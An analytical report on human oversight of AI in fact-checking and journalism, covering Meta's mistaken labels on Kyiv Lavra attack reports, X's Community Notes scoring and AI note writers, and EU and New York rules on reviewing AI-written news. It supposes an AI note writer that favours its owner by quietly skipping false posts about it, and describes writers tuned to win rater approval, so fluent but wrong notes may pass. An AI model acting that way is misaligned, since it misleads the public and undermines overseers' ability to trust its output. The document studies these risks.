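In June 2026 Meta labelled true reports about a Russian attack as false. On the night of 15 June, a drone hit the roof of the Dormition Cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery. The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* describes what happened next.

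AFP checked three images circulating online. Two supposedly showed photographers setting up outside the monastery before the attack, and Russian propaganda channels used them to suggest that Ukraine had staged it. The third showed the cathedral in flames. All three appeared to contain SynthID, a hidden watermark for images made or edited with AI. But the third image had also spread widely among people who thought it was a real photo. A spokesman for the Orthodox Church of Ukraine had posted it during the attack after someone sent it to him, and Ukrainian media had republished it.

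Facebook and Instagram first restricted posts that contained this third image, including one by the Kyiv Independent that Instagram flagged on 25 June. Then posts with authentic photographs and accurate reports of the fire began to receive "false information" labels that cited AFP's article. Facebook showed these posts lower in the feed and stopped recommending them, and some lost their advertising income. SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026) reports that Ukrainians in Australia got the notices too. Nataliia Shknieieva, who had shared the news from Sydney, was told that her post was false according to Meta's fact-checking partner.

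Meta told The Kyiv Independent that the ratings resulted from a technical error and that it had removed them. It did not say whether the error was in the matching, but that is the most likely explanation, because the labels cited a check of three particular images and appeared on posts with different ones. AFP's finding about the three images seems to have been sound, and nothing suggests that an AI had judged the attack itself to be invented.

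The posts with the third image are a harder case because the software may have matched them correctly. The picture was probably artificial, but the fire was real, and a reader who sees "false information" on a report of the fire could easily conclude that it never happened. A notice saying that the picture appeared to be AI-generated but that the attack had taken place would have been accurate. Someone who looked at the posts would probably have distinguished the picture from the event.

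Users and journalists exposed the error, which they could do because Meta notifies people when it labels their posts. Meta had removed the labels by the time the Kyiv Independent published its article, but it's unclear when, so we can't say how long the correction took. Meanwhile, one Ukrainian academic wrote that Facebook seemed to be conducting a targeted operation to block reports of the bombing.

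AFP's name appeared on verdicts about posts it had never rated, and readers could not tell these from its real verdicts. Automatic matching can lead to a fact-checker being blamed for software's mistakes, even if no one intends it. A label could help by stating whether the fact-checker rated the post or software matched it.

### AI inside fact-checking organisations

Fact-checkers also use matching in their own work, mostly at an earlier and safer stage. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has developed software that monitors news and broadcasts, picks out checkable claims, and flags repeats of claims the charity has already checked. Its staff decide which claims to investigate and what verdict to give.

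A false alarm from such a tool wastes a few seconds of a fact-checker's time. A missed claim is more serious, because no one may ever look at it. The software doesn't publish anything about anyone in either case.

Using a language model to write the first version of a check is riskier, because the editor starts with a fluent argument for one answer. People in the experiments on AI verdicts often accepted such arguments even when the arguments were wrong. Professional editors may do better, but an organisation would have to test its own editors to find out. Time saved per correct article, after subtracting the time spent repairing bad drafts, is a much better measure of the gain than the number of drafts produced.

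AI can also help establish where a picture came from, as the watermark did in the Kyiv case. The fact-checker still had to find out whether the cathedral had burned.

### What the codes require

Meta requires its European partners to be accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). Under the IFCN's code of principles, organisations must treat all sides by the same standard, disclose their funding, explain their methods and correct mistakes openly. They must also give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. The EFCSN's code also sets standards for methods, ethics and transparency.

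These duties apply to the organisation whatever software it uses. A fact-checker who published a machine's verdict without being able to show the evidence would break the rule on sources, even if the verdict was right. The codes are less useful for proving that an editor did more than approve a draft. To prove that, an organisation would need to record what the editor changed and which sources they opened.

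The bigger gap is that the codes bind fact-checkers but not Meta. An assessor can examine how AFP established that three images were artificial, but the accreditation doesn't cover the software that applied AFP's conclusion to other people's photographs. In the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, platforms commit to using fact-checkers' work consistently in all member states and languages. Meta's reports under that code give the number of labels for each country. They would be much more useful for judging oversight if they also gave the precision of the matching, measured by having independent fact-checkers examine a random sample of labelled posts.

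## Community Notes: AI writes the notes, people decide which are shown

On Meta's platforms, software can put a fact-checker's verdict on posts that nobody has looked at. On X, software writes many of the corrections, but each one appears under a post only after enough people rate it helpful.

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers propose short notes, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which a published note cut resharing of the post by 45% to 62%. But X publishes only about one in ten proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most misleading posts have passed their peak.

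### How the algorithm scores a note

Birdwatch at first recommended any note with at least 84% helpful ratings, which a group of like-minded people could easily arrange. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced this rule. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

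"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline is how favourably people rate notes in general, and leniency is how much more or less generous this rater is than others. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms cannot account for.

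The software adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, so people who have rated the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint values. Nobody enters the raters' politics, but in practice negative values correspond to the political left and positive values to the right.

X's core rule requires a note to have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and to pass some further checks. The model also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so it attributes a note's popularity mostly to viewpoint when either could explain it.

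In this invented example, 40 people rate each of four notes. The baseline is 0.2, every rater has average leniency, and the raters' viewpoints are −0.8 on the left and +0.8 on the right. The scores include the penalties.

| Note | "Helpful" ratings from the right | "Helpful" ratings from the left | Share helpful | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.58 | No |
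| B | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.65 | No |
| C | 40 of 40 | nobody rated it | 100% | 0.18 | 0.72 | No |
| D | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.00 | Yes |

Everyone who rated note C liked it, but they were all on the right. The model can predict their ratings almost perfectly by adding the baseline (0.2), the note's small helpfulness score (0.18) and the match of viewpoints (0.8 × 0.72, or 0.58), for a total of 0.96. The old rule would have published B, C and D, but the new one publishes only D, even though B has the same share of helpful ratings as D.

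Because of the penalty, a note also needs a minimum number of ratings. If *k* people rate a note, their ratings must exceed what baseline, leniency and viewpoint predict by an average of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*). This threshold is 0.44 with 100 ratings and 0.76 with 10. At a baseline of 0.2, the largest possible excess is 0.8, so even a note that everyone likes needs at least nine ratings.

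Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed the other main checks, and estimated that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them to be published. Among those old enough for rating to have finished, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% none after the third.

### How an AI writer gets in

In July 2025 X announced a pilot in which outside developers could build AI note writers. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI accounts would be able to propose notes but not rate them. The first AI writer was admitted on 2 September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Staff of SpaceXAI, the company behind X and its chatbot Grok, wrote the paper. Raters can see that a note is AI-generated.

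A new AI writer first submits practice notes, and X's software checks the latest 50:

- At least 95% must contain links that open.
- A classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.
- A second model predicts from the text whether people will find a note helpful, judging whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that people have rated helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

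None of these checks shows that a note is true or that the linked page supports it. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process, 32 had published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

X then sets a daily quota based on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes

Suppose a writer has submitted 200 notes, of which people have rated 36 helpful and 6 not helpful, with the other 158 undecided. Its hit rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. X also limits how fast a writer can grow, and cuts it to two notes a day if people reject at least eight of its last ten decided notes. (The calculation over the last 14 days leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't suffer for choosing obscure posts.)

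This is a demanding standard. In a comparable set of notes by human writers, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would normally allow an AI writer about five notes a day. But the quota depends on raters' approval, so a false note that raters like increases it as much as a true one.

### X's own writer

The most active AI author is X's own Community Writer, which SpaceXAI has released as open-source software. It uses the same public interface as AI writers built by outside developers and has to meet the same quotas. It gets posts to write notes on from feeds that X compiles from users' requests for a note and from signs such as people asking Grok whether a post is true.

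One model predicts which of these posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and write drafts, unless they find that the post needs no correction or that there aren't good enough sources. One version was also trained on what people previously rated as helpful. Several filters then review the drafts. One predicts how people will rate the note, and another compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. For posts with pictures or video, a third filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources.

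After a note is submitted, a deletion model checks its incoming ratings every 60 seconds. The model can withdraw the note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail.

Software therefore does most of the selecting. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed contained about 683,000 posts. The first model kept 117,000 of them, Grok drafted notes for 77,000, and the filters let through notes on about 9,000. People rated notes on 946 of those posts as helpful. Raters can stop a bad note that reaches them, but they can't restore a good draft that a filter has removed, and they never learn that it existed.

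Miller and colleagues report that in those four weeks the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per note shown as all other writers combined. Some of that reduction comes from withdrawing weak notes early. The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI together, grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

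Of the posts that had a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw no reason to propose an alternative. Some people may have been satisfied with the AI's note, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually writes one first. X could find out by withholding AI notes from a random set of posts for which notes were requested and counting how many notes people wrote.

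### Are the AI's notes better than people's?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. People rated 13.07% of the AI notes helpful enough to show, against 18.02% of the human ones. (The study is independent of X's measurements, though both researchers had earlier written a proposal for AI note writers with members of X's staff.)

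The AI was at a disadvantage because it could write only after enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write at once. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. The median human note got 51 ratings and the median AI note got 22, and the scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18. A slightly larger share of the AI notes was also good enough to show, but that difference could be chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings tied 71% of the time.

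R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found the opposite of Li and Bakker's raw result. X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. R Street counted human notes on every kind of post, including obscure ones that few people rate. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts their AI had also chosen, where human notes did twice as well. The share of notes shown is therefore a poor measure of who writes better.

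Raters' reasons are more informative. In Li and Bakker's data, raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative. When they criticised a note, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%), but were much more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%). R Street found the same weakness. For example, one AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke.

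### When people correct the AI's drafts

Since February 2026, X has also had "collaborative notes". An experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and people rate the draft and suggest changes. Grok can then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written on 10,600 posts up to early May.

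Grok was more likely to adopt a suggestion if it was specific and could be checked. It adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of editorial suggestions, but only 1% of personal value judgements. The final versions scored higher on average than the first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, because the system replaces badly rated versions most readily, and a version that scored low by bad luck will tend to be followed by one that scores higher.

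Yet X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A shortage of raters seems to be a large part of the problem. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, half the number a single note needs in practice. X treats each version as a new note, so its ratings start from zero, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

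The raters who took part were also more politically polarised than usual, which makes agreement harder. About three quarters of the posts had no other note, so they may have been difficult. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that people's suggestions made the notes worse, but it does show that asking reviewers to improve a text takes more of their time than asking them to accept or reject it. X was already short of raters.

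### What the raters can stop

In Baum and Laux's terms, the raters are a gate, since a note stays hidden unless they approve it. This gives them real power over the outcome, even when X's own software wrote the note. By contrast, when Meta's matching software went wrong over the Kyiv monastery, the labels appeared first and people had to get them removed.

Most notes stay hidden, which is good when the note is wrong. In one example from CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center found a bot's note that said a September 2025 incident happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in 2021. Raters did not approve it. But when a correct note stays hidden for lack of ratings, the false post goes uncorrected. Community Notes therefore works better as oversight of AI writers than as a remedy for misinformation.

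Notes can also reach the public without being approved. In October 2025 a bot proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was new, and X never published the note, but contributors could see the draft. Screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. X could reduce this risk by marking every draft as unapproved across its text.

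Another strength is that X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, with contributors' identities disguised, so Laprevotte, R Street and both university teams could check the system without asking permission. A regulator would have to request the same information about Meta's matching software. X also asks randomly chosen users to rate some notes, as a check on the volunteers, who choose what to rate. In Laprevotte's data, 91% of these users' helpful-or-not verdicts on published notes were "helpful".

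One careless rater among many does less harm than a careless moderator working alone, but a determined rater can still do damage. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could block 24% of the notes it targeted under X's current scoring. Getting bad notes published was much harder, and five accounts working together succeeded with only 4% of those they tried. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. This would have added about 36,000 notes in the ten months studied, but it would also have raised the five accounts' success rate from 4% to 18%.

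### The designers' own warnings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, a team that included three X employees, argued for letting AI write notes as long as only people rated them. They listed four risks: persuasive but inaccurate notes, too much work for raters, uniform writing, and human writers losing interest.

Raters' time is already short. Of the notes still undecided in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, so they had practically no chance of being shown. X's deletion model and quotas save effort, but people still rate notes that nobody wanted. R Street counted 277,000 ratings that called an AI note unnecessary, and estimates that they took volunteers 6,900 hours.

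The evidence on whether human participation has declined is mixed. Indicator found that between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, but the number mostly fell in 2025. R Street found that people still wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI writing grew. Neither series covers the summer of 2026, when X's own AI writer was producing half of the notes shown.

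**Uniform writing** is harder to judge because nobody seems to have measured it. A system that compares each draft with the notes that succeeded last week presumably pushes notes towards one style. A dull style does little harm, but the same model may also overlook the same kinds of false post every day, which would be more serious.

**Persuasive but inaccurate notes** are the most serious risk to oversight. The Community Writer's choice of posts, the training of one of its writers, and its main filter are all designed to produce notes that people will rate as helpful. In the experiments on AI verdicts, wrong explanations persuaded people. If fluent but wrong notes can do the same, each of these steps can make such notes more common, even if no one intends it.

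The scoring formula doesn't account for whether a rater opened the source. R Street assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half, including reading the post and assessing the note. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took longer than that just to check a claim against passages the researchers had found for them.

Agreement between left and right doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI writer proposes a note under the parent's post about lead in the school's water. The note is polite and relevant, and says that official tests found no lead, but the county report it links to is two years old. Of 40 raters, evenly split between left and right, 39 find the note helpful, and one opens the report, sees the date and objects. With the same assumptions as in the earlier example, the note scores 0.63 and X publishes it. The algorithm protects against errors that divide people politically,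 but here nearly all the raters on both sides missed the report's date.

Li and colleagues suggested that AI could help raters, for example by having one model argue against a note and another argue for it. There is some reason for optimism, since arguments for and against helped people catch planted errors in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on illegal posts. But a model from the same company as the one that wrote the note might also miss the old date.

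### When the platform is the main author

Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026, and X's June figures attribute more than half to its own writer. X is therefore the largest author, and it also compiles the feeds, sets the quotas and runs the scoring. The Community Writer gets no special access, and outsiders can inspect its code. These safeguards are meaningful, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. If X changed the admission model or the quota formula in a way that suited Grok's style, the same rule would apply to every writer, but Grok would benefit most.

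A platform's AI writer could also show bias by not drafting notes on false posts by the platform's owner or about its business, which would leave raters with no draft to approve. Researchers could test for this by using the public feeds and notes to compare how often the Community Writer responds to similar posts about X and about its competitors. They would probably need X's internal logs to learn whether Grok had declined to write a note or a filter had rejected its draft.

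The raters' power makes this much more than nominal oversight. Its effectiveness depends on how many of the AI's factual errors they catch, and none of X's June figures measures that. Miller and colleagues cite research that found 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that research was published in 2024, before X admitted AI writers.

An outside group could measure the current error rate by randomly selecting 1,000 published AI notes and 1,000 published human notes, then having professional fact-checkers open every source without knowing who wrote the note. If about 3% were wrong, the estimate for each set of notes would be accurate to within roughly one percentage point. At an hour per note, the work would take one person about a year. The group would also have to check a sample of the notes that raters rejected or left undecided to find out what share of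 errors the raters stop.

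## Human review before publication: an EU test, a union contract and a New York bill

EU law demands more of AI-written text about public affairs than X demands of AI-written Community Notes, whose raters don't have to open a source. Publishers must label such text to disclose the use of AI unless it has had genuine human review or editorial control. A union contract at the American news company Politico went further by requiring human oversight of AI tools, with no option to use a label instead. A New York bill would have imposed a similar duty on every news organisation, but legislators removed that duty before passing the rest of the bill.

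### When EU law requires a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers organisations that use AI to generate or alter text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose the use of AI unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Unlike Article 14, the rule doesn't depend on whether the system is high-risk, so it covers a local newspaper that uses an ordinary chatbot. Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

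The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, interpret "public interest" broadly to include politics, the courts, public health, the environment and consumer safety. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and an AI-written storm warning that a weather service posts on social media, but not an AI-written fantasy novel. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the rule means.

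Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, at once or one after another. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it is therefore not published. If 10,000 parents each ask a chatbot whether their school's water is safe, it can give them all the same wrong answer, and Article 50(4) won't apply to any of the replies. A local newspaper that ran the same text would have to label it or have a person review it. Article 50(1) does require chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. The position is less clear when a search engine writes one summary and shows the stored copy to everyone who types the same question, but that looks much more like publishing.

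### What counts as review

The exemption accepts either human review or editorial control. The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. They define editorial control as a responsible editor's power, exercised in practice, to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as an untrustworthy source.

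In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the definition of review focuses on epistemic access and the definition of editorial control on causal power. Effective oversight needs both, but the exemption requires only one. A freelance chemist might notice that an article has confused two units of lead concentration but be unable to stop publication, while the editor who could stop it might not know that the units differ. This gap matters little in most newsrooms, because the editor who checks an article can also reject it. It is more serious in companies and public bodies, where a specialist may check the text while the communications department decides whether to publish it.

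The guidelines also list what does not count: spell-checking, grammar correction, merely having an editorial policy, automated review, and cursory approval by someone who does not engage with the substance. Excluding cursory approval makes this stricter than most human oversight rules that platforms face.

If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. Suppose an editor approves an accurate article headlined "Tests find lead in water at one school", and software that tests headlines changes this to "Lead found in county's school water", which misleadingly suggests that other schools are affected. The publisher now needs to label the article or have it reviewed again. The same would apply if a tool that shortens approved articles for an app changed what an article says.

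Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The guidelines ask publishers to make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find. That party can be a person, a company or a post such as editor-in-chief, so readers learn whom to complain to, but not who reviewed a particular text or whether anyone did. Allowing publishers to name a company or post is probably right, because naming a junior editor would expose her to abuse and a company is better able to pay damages.

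### Three workflows

A newspaper uses AI to translate its reporter's article about the school's water, and a bilingual editor compares the result with the original. The guidelines give a reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label. The comparison matters because the software could turn 15 micrograms of lead per litre into 15 milligrams, a thousand times as much, in a sentence that still reads well. An editor who saw only the translation could correct its grammar and miss the error, and correcting grammar doesn't count as review.

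Another newspaper has one model write an article and a second model check and edit it, after which a person corrects the punctuation. The guidelines reject almost exactly this arrangement. The second model may remove many errors, perhaps more than a tired editor would, but the exemption requires human review. The editor can still use the second model as an aid. For example, it could list each claim beside the passage that supports it and leave her to judge the claims. The DeepMind experiment suggests that such a tool would be safer if it showed her the evidence without a verdict.

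The third case is an editor who approves 60 AI summaries an hour. The guidelines set no minimum time, so one minute per summary isn't automatically too short. If she edited the original articles that morning and each summary has two sentences, a minute might be enough. If the articles came from other desks, she can't check the facts in that time, and her approval is probably cursory. Being free to reject any summary would not be sufficient, because the guidelines define editorial control as control that somebody exercises in practice.

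AI-written Community Notes probably fail the same test and so need a label in the EU, partly because it is doubtful that X holds editorial responsibility for them.

### Showing that somebody reviewed the text

Publishers can show that they comply in two main ways. They can sign a voluntary code of practice, whose final version the Commission published on 10 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content* (2026). The code covers the design and placement of labels, and cases involving human review and editorial responsibility. The guidelines recommend it especially to organisations without professional editorial standards of their own. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial processes instead.

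Letting newspapers use their own standards saves them from duplicating paperwork, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a policy alone proves nothing. A newspaper would have to show that its staff followed the policy for the text in question.

As with fact-checkers, a convincing record would show what the editor changed and which sources she opened. It would also need to show any change software made after she approved the text. A program can find those changes by comparing the approved and published versions.

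The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that protects the independence of the media, gives publishers another reason to review AI text. Under Article 18, a media company can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent and meets several other conditions, including that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. If the platform accepts the declaration and later wants to restrict the company's content for breaking its terms, it must normally give its reasons first and allow 24 hours for a reply. A local newspaper could then contest a demotion before it takes effect, rather than wait weeks for an appeal.

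Labelling AI content does not satisfy this condition. The AI Act lets a newspaper publish AI summaries that nobody has reviewed, as long as it labels them, but the newspaper can't then truthfully make the declaration. It could therefore lose the advance notice for all its journalism because of a few unreviewed summaries. The main weakness is that the publisher vouches for itself, and a platform can't check what happens in the newsroom.

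### The Politico arbitration

Many newsrooms have published guidelines on AI, but Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, complains that management can change them at will and nobody can enforce them (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026). Politico's union contract included a promise of human oversight, so the staff could take the company to arbitration over it.

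The PEN Guild's contract covers about 260 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*. It required Politico to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI products so that the union could bargain over them. AI products also had to meet the same editorial guidelines as human journalists and be subject to human oversight, according to *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom*.

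The dispute concerned two products. Politico used Live Summaries to post AI-written accounts of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. Capitol AI Report-Builder was a tool for subscribers to its specialist service, Politico Pro. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, before the debate summaries appeared. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that, for both products, Politico had broken the contract by giving no notice and by using the technology without human oversight.

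The arbitrator's reasoning about Live Summaries rested on how they reached readers. According to the union's account in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025), the summaries appeared in prominent positions on the homepage "without human editing" and outside the normal content system. An editor would normally read the text in that system, so an AI tool that bypasses it also skips that review.

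The Politico finding suggests that somebody had to look at the text of the summaries, and that it would not have been enough to argue that staff oversaw the system because they chose the events, configured the tool and could switch it off. The Amsterdam court took a similar view when X pointed to the people who had set the parameters of its detection software.

The ruling on the Report-Builder covers more than EU law does. If only the subscriber who requested a report can see it, the report resembles the chatbot summary that the Commission's guidelines treat as unpublished, so Article 50(4) would not require a label or a reviewer. Yet a subscriber has more reason to trust a report with Politico's name on it than an answer from a general chatbot.

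It is hard to see how an editor could oversee such a tool case by case, because a report doesn't exist until a subscriber asks for it, and the subscriber presumably expects it within a minute or so. Politico could have held each report until an editor had read it, but that would have removed most of the tool's appeal. It could also have had journalists test the tool on a few hundred realistic questions before launch and check a sample of real reports every week. The contract's general wording leaves open whether such system-level oversight would have been enough.

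The dispute ended with Politico shutting down both tools, according to NewsGuild. That stopped whatever errors the tools were making, but it left no example of oversight that would have satisfied the arbitrator. Politico had also failed to give notice, so it would have lost part of the case even if an editor had read every summary.

The union called the ruling an important precedent for the American news industry. The ruling does not bind other publishers, though unions elsewhere can use it in negotiations and arbitrators may find it persuasive. A contract has a clear advantage over a law in enforcing oversight because the people who can complain work in the newsroom and notice when a tool bypasses the editors, whereas readers see only the finished text. But a union also exists to protect jobs, so it could have good reasons to fight a tool that made fewer mistakes than its members do. It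 could also give up the oversight clause in a later negotiation in return for higher pay.

### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), which Senator Patricia Fahy introduced in July 2025, would put similar duties into state law for news, weather, traffic, sports and entertainment in any medium. Any content that AI created in whole or in material part would need review before publication by a human worker with the authority to approve, deny or modify it.

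This version of the bill required both a label and human review for news content that was substantially AI-made. If the content was eligible for copyright, it needed only the review. The bill was therefore stricter than Article 50(4) about when a person had to review content, but much looser about what the review had to involve. It did not require the reviewer to know the subject or check facts, and it set no penalty for skipping the review. A worker who had the power to reject articles but approved them all after a glance would arguably have complied.

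In February 2026 the New York State Senate still presented human review as a central part of the bill. The next printed version, which BillTrack50's *NY S08451* dates to 28 May, removed it, along with the protections against job losses, the safeguards for confidential sources and the duty to tell journalists which AI tools their employer uses. It kept only the labelling requirement. A third version, dated 1 June, set fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and let the attorney general seek court orders against violators.

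The legislature passed this version in early June. The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) gives the votes as 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly.

The sponsors do not seem to have explained publicly why they dropped the review. Industry opposition is the most likely reason. In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association describes the original provisions as a serious burden on newsrooms and notes that the final bill left them out. The association had helped form a coalition that it says included nearly every news organisation in the state.

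A second plausible reason is constitutional. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, partly because it intruded on the work of editors. A law that specifies who must approve an article before publication also intrudes on that work. Opponents object even to the label. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that it forces news organisations to take a position on a public controversy, and that officials could misuse the power to seek court orders.

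The same objection would be weaker against a rule like the EU's, because a publisher that doesn't want the state to define its editing can use a label instead. It would still apply in part, because American critics also object to compulsory labels.

### A copyright test in place of a review test

The bill that passed still takes human work into account indirectly, by exempting content that is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only what a human has created. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) explains that, under federal guidance, a work containing AI-generated material is eligible if it reflects enough human authorship, which officials and courts judge case by case.

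Authorship is a poor measure of oversight, because an editor can check a text thoroughly without writing any of it. The table shows how both laws apply to an AI-written article at a newspaper that accepts editorial responsibility.

| What the editor does | Label in the EU? | Label under the New York bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every fact, finds no errors and changes nothing | No | Probably |
| Rewrites half of it in a livelier style and checks nothing | Yes | Probably not |
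| Checks every fact and rewrites half of it | No | Probably not |
| Corrects the spelling | Yes | Probably |

The laws lead to opposite results in the first two cases. New York's bill would require a label on the article that somebody had verified and exempt the one that nobody had checked. The practical effect might be small in either direction, since the broadcasters' association believes nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright.

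Both laws are also hard to enforce against publishers that hide their identity. Fahy told the Senate that, soon after she introduced the bill, a website falsely reported that it had already passed. The site named no directors or sources, and she thought AI had clearly written the story. A publisher like that is unlikely to add a label voluntarily, and the attorney general would have to find out who runs it before taking action, so the law would mostly burden newsrooms that are easy to identify.

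Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, and by early December she had apparently not announced a decision. If she signs, it will take effect 60 days later. In December 2025 she signed a law that requires labels on advertisements with AI-generated performers, but American courts protect advertising less strongly than journalism.

More recently, however, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI systems warn users about possible inaccuracies. She did so on 20 November 2026, partly because the bill might violate free speech (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). That bill covered artistic as well as factual output, so the FAIR News Act is narrower, but the Act regulates news, which has some of the strongest free speech protection. Hochul could also sign the Act on condition that legislators amend it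 next year. She made such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she decided in November (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).

### Can editors review at newsroom speed?

The technology site CNET relied on human review that missed many errors. In late 2022 it began publishing financial explainers drafted by AI, which it said its editors had reviewed and fact-checked. After outsiders found basic mistakes in an article about compound interest, CNET rechecked all 77 articles and corrected 41. Many of the corrections were minor, and we don't know how long the editors had spent on each article, but an editor with a calculator could have checked most of the claims.

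Time limits human review. The table shows the estimated checking time for a newsroom that publishes 60 AI summaries an hour, each with four claims. The figure of two and a half minutes per claim comes from the experiment by Si and colleagues, and the four minutes for comparing a summary with its article is an assumption.

| What the editor does | Minutes per summary | Summaries per editor per hour | Editors needed |
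|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary and approves it | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Compares it with the original article | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Checks each claim against outside sources | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Comparing an AI summary with the original article should count as fact-checking if another journalist has already verified the original. If AI also wrote the original, someone has to check the claims against outside sources. When a company assigns one editor to 60 summaries an hour, she has a minute for each, and even a conscientious editor can then give only the kind of approval that the guidelines exclude.

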